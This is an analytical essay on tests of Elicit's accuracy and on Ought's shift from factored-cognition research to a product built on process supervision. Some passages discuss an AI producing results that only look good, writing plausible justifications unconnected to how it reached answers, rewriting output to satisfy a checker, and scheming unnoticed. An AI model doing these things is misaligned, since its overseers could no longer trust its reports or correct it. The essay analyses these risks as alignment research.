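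Using Elicit as the second reviewer still leaves people with a good deal of work. Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that whenever Elicit and the human reviewer gave the same answer, it was correct. If two correct answers always counted as the same, the totals imply that the two reviewers agreed on between 410 and 490 of the 602 data points. Someone would still have to settle the other 112 to 192, or 19% to 32%. Always choosing the human reviewer's answer would leave accuracy at 86.7%, so the person settling disagreements would have to check the source paper to improve on that.

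The arrangement also requires that a person and Elicit seldom make the same mistake, since shared mistakes go unnoticed. The team found no errors in at least 410 answers on which the two agreed, which would normally mean that the true error rate was below 1%. However, the abstract doesn't explain how the team reached its consensus answers. If they returned to the papers only to settle disagreements, every agreed answer would have counted as correct automatically.

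Helms Andersen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing Elicit with ChatGPT. The two tools made only one identical error, and the team concludes that the tools' errors rarely overlap. But both tools got the same extraction wrong four times, which would have happened only once or twice if their errors were unrelated. All four cases involved data in tables. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some data are hard for both tools, and a tired human reader might make mistakes on the same tables.

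The risk also depends on the type of question. Two reviewers who both misread a sample size will probably write down different numbers, and someone will notice the discrepancy. If both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must have given the same answer. About half of the variables that Lagisz and colleagues tried were yes-or-no questions. Asking for the wording of a funding statement, not just whether the paper has one, would reveal some of these shared mistakes.

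## What the tests say about Ought's move to a product

Checking each of Elicit's answers against the source paper is close to the idea Ought started from. Its researchers wanted to know whether checking small steps would let people trust AI on hard questions, and they came to see a research tool as a good way to test this. The accuracy tests bear on that idea, but less directly than it might seem.

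### From experiments with people to a company

Ought studied whether a group could solve a hard problem if each person saw only a small part of it, and called this research programme factored cognition. If so, people might one day hand hard questions to AI in small pieces and check each piece, even when nobody could check the final answer.

In one early experiment, programmers worked on a puzzle in turns of about ten minutes, with only their predecessors' notes to guide them. According to one second-hand account, they spent most of their time catching up and repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

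In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up a task to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. Ought (2020) tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Judges rated single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. If they found any step unconvincing, the claim counted as false.

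Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, in which quotes support subclaims and subclaims support the claim, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims (69%) correctly. Calling every claim false would have been correct for 51%. But Ought chose the cut-offs for counting a step as convincing after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. One-level arguments gave 65%, so the second level added almost no measurable accuracy, although the programme relied on deeper arguments to reach harder questions.

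Some errors came from missing context. Quotes about "rich kids" and "brats" suggested that a film's activists were in high school. The whole review made it clear that they were older, but no short quote did.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Wei Dai, a regular there, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Ought had finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and started building Elicit.

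Elicit was originally a forecasting tool. Users broke a question into parts and entered probabilities, and Elicit turned these into a forecast. According to Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), the software would gradually take over the reasoning while users checked it, which would make forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Ought then concluded that forecasters mostly lacked good research rather than good forecasting software, and refocused Elicit on literature reviews. By August 2022, about 10,000 people were using it each month.

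That month Ought's staff answered questions on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Asked why they were building a product instead of working directly on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), they replied that when an early experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method or the choice of task was to blame. They expected a product to supply realistic tasks and faster feedback. They also saw a risk that the features users wanted might teach them nothing about alignment, and that the best fix for a product problem might just be a bigger model. They added that Ought would probably have "a harder time making good choices here" as a for-profit.

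Thirteen months later, on 25 September, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept an equity stake. Three directors without conflicts of interest in the new company approved the sale: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years. Elicit had raised $9 million by then and raised another $22 million in February 2025.

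### Ought's case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the theory in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), better known as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers can train an AI system on how good its results look (outcome supervision) or build it from steps that people understand and can check (process supervision). With no record of similar telescopes to go by, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

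Literature review is the essay's main example. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements can't easily test the answer, but can check whether the search found the right trials and whether those trials were sound.

Ought expected two benefits. People could use AI on questions with no results to learn from, such as the effects of a policy decades from now. Developers would also avoid training AI systems to produce results that only look good. Ought thought such training could end in catastrophe once the systems were powerful enough.

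The essay also concedes that training a whole system on its results almost always improves any single measure, so developers will tend to abandon process supervision unless it performs about as well. Ought's staff therefore wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that other developers would copy "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". One LessWrong commenter on the essay doubted its premise and thought people might do better to spend their limited time specifying good outcomes.

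### Splitting up a question about placebos

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on three of Elicit's tasks. One was to identify the placebo, if any, used in a randomized trial.

Elicit's existing method used a ranking model to pick the paragraph it ranked most relevant, and a GPT-3 model to answer from that paragraph alone. It correctly identified whether a trial used a placebo in 71% of 48 trials, and it described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. All 14 mistakes about whether there was a placebo occurred in trials that did use one, where the ranking model had missed the clearest passage.

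The team, all at Ought, replaced this with a longer procedure:

1. Identify the groups in the trial, describe each one, and ask whether any looks like a placebo group. If one does, ask whether participants could tell which group they were in.
2. Ask of every paragraph whether it shows that there was a placebo, and combine the answers.
3. Combine the conclusions of steps 1 and 2.
4. To describe the placebo, rank the paragraphs and answer from several of the best ones.

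Accuracy rose to 98% on whether a trial had a placebo and 65% on what the placebo was. The team could inspect every step, and found that nearly all of the gain on the first question came from reading every paragraph. Step 1, which copied how the researchers read a trial, contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also flagged that participants might have known which group they were in. A simple rule that looked for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first question, only two trials behind. But the rule described just 10% of the placebos correctly, so the longer procedure helped on the harder question.

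On the other two tasks, accuracy rose from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing papers. Roughly half of each gain came from choosing paragraphs better. The rest came from adding experts' example answers to the prompt, which has little to do with splitting up a task. Two extra steps, pruning the chosen paragraphs and adding context to them, each cut accuracy on the treatment question from 61% to 54%.

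Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers and used them to decide which steps needed work. That is a sensible way to build software, but it doesn't cover the case that motivated the theory, where nobody has the answers.

### Did decomposition make Elicit more accurate?

None of the independent accuracy studies compared Elicit with the same model run without the separate steps. Elicit performed about as well as ChatGPT in the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, and better than the CSIRO team's GPT-4-Turbo set-ups. But these systems also differed in their prompts and probably in how they handled papers, so neither result isolates the effect of decomposition.

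The best evidence comes from Elicit's own researchers and suggests that the benefit shrinks as models improve. In *Factored Verification*, published within weeks of the spin-out, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tested a way to detect hallucinations in summaries. A language model splits the summary into claims and checks each one against the source, and the method combines the results into a probability that the whole summary is correct. They used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark of summaries with and without planted errors.

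With ChatGPT, checking claims separately was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% when one prompt did everything. With GPT-4, separate checks scored 76.2% and ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt scored 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparisons differ slightly, because the GPT-4 version used the model's probabilities and the ChatGPT version used yes-or-no answers, but the drop in the advantage of separate checks from about eight points to less than one is still striking.

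Separate checks helped more when George and Stuhlmüller used them to correct summaries. When GPT-4 listed the false claims in its own summary and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. When it received criticisms of individual sentences instead, the number fell from 1.26 to 0.69. Some of that fall may not be real, because the same kind of check produced the criticisms and counted the remaining errors. A summary rewritten to satisfy a checker should score better with that checker, whether or not it is more accurate. This is a small version of the problem Ought had warned about with outcome supervision.

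The benefit will probably shrink with models that can read a whole paper at once. The GPT-3 model in the placebo study could read only about 3,000 words at a time, less than most papers, so the text had to be divided. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of their gains to better use of long texts, and newer models that can read a full paper need much less help with that. These models might still gain from splitting up harder judgments, but only a new comparison could show that.

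The search failures are also weak evidence against decomposition. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit lost far more papers when searching than when screening. Its search matched embeddings, and the 2022 essay's example of outcome supervision is a search engine of roughly that kind, tuned on users' ratings. So the larger loss came at the step that least resembled Ought's ideal. A traditional keyword search, which a reviewer can read line by line, found far more papers, although Elicit's search was limited to 500 results and the keyword search was not.

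### Can people check the steps?

Elicit shows users its screening criteria, its reasons and a supporting quote for each extracted answer, and reviewers who tested it have praised this. But it doesn't show why its semantic search ranked one paper above another, and Lau and Golder found that the screening cut-off treated papers with identical scores differently.

When Lagisz and colleagues ran the same extraction again, most of Elicit's answers stayed the same, but most of the quotes and written reasons changed. If the reasons produced the answers, one might expect them to change together. Perhaps Elicit reaches an answer in some other way and then writes a plausible justification. In that case, a person who approves the justification hasn't supervised the process that produced the answer.

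But a paper can support the same answer in several places, and two explanations can make the same point in different words. The instability therefore weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that Elicit's steps reveal how it reached an answer. It weakens the practical case for showing quotes even less, because if a quote gives the sample size as 84, a reviewer can confirm that number however the model arrived at it.

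Reppert and colleagues describe a design that would remove the doubt by making the answer depend on the reasoning. One model call writes the reasoning, and a second answers from that reasoning alone, without access to the paper. Testers could also probe the existing product from outside by deleting the quoted passage from a paper and checking whether the answer changes.

Visible steps also help only if people use them to catch errors, and it is far from certain that they do. When George and Stuhlmüller had non-experts judge academic claims, the raters agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones. The two researchers thought they would have missed many of the errors themselves without GPT-4's criticisms. The published extraction tests scored Elicit's answers but did not measure how many wrong answers a reviewer notices when the quote is on the screen.

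### Did the move succeed as alignment research?

The case that Elicit continued Ought's work is fairly strong. Elicit kept Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning, and most of the staff moved with it. Christiano, whom Ought credits with many of the ideas behind process supervision, was one of the directors who approved the sale. In its section on alignment, *Factored Verification* presents its method as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In 2026 the company still cites process supervision and factored verification. Commercial success was also part of Ought's plan, since it wanted other developers to copy the approach out of self-interest, and a nonprofit prototype with few users would have done little to show them that the approach could succeed.

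On the other hand, the research programme on human judgment stopped with its main question unanswered, and Ought went nearly dormant. Ought had planned to expand from literature reviews to other research tasks, and then to organizational planning and personal decisions. Much of the product's development in 2025 and 2026 went into larger and more elaborate systematic reviews, with the highest limits reserved for Enterprise customers. Those reviews are valuable, but they are very different from the forecasting and AI policy questions Ought originally cared about.

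Elicit's choice of models also fits the staff's 2022 worry about bigger models. Ought had hoped that breaking tasks into parts would let smaller models do each one, because a small model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed. By late 2025, Elicit's paid plans ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a large general model from another company. Ought never expected to avoid such models entirely, and a large model confined to a narrow step may be easier to supervise than one working freely. But because Elicit depends on buying the strongest available model, its example is weak evidence that developers can do without one.

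Some critics thought the programme was hopeless well before the spin-out. They argued on the Alignment Forum in 2022 that companies split up intellectual work badly despite strong incentives to do it well. Defenders replied that copies of one AI model would have fewer conflicting interests than employees and could learn an elaborate shared procedure much more easily. Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, called trading real-world examples an "endless and uninteresting game" and preferred to discuss how the field could learn from its results.

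Elicit's accuracy can't settle that argument, because systematic reviewing is unusually easy to split into parts. Reviewers had split it into searching, screening and extraction long before language models existed. Elicit's accuracy at those stages is weak evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to split.

Accuracy figures show whether Elicit is good enough to compete, which the theory requires. They can't show whether other developers adopted process supervision because of Elicit, or what Ought would have learned as a nonprofit. They also don't measure whether researchers reason better with the tool. In 2022 Ought's staff said they would probably run a formal evaluation of Elicit's usefulness "at some point", perhaps a randomized trial.

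Every accuracy test needs an answer key, but Ought's theory is about questions that have none, and this is the hardest gap to close. Ought's film-review experiment suggests a way around it, because the experts knew the answers and the judges did not. A similar test of Elicit would give reviewers Elicit's criteria, quotes and reasons without the papers, then count how many of the wrong answers they caught.
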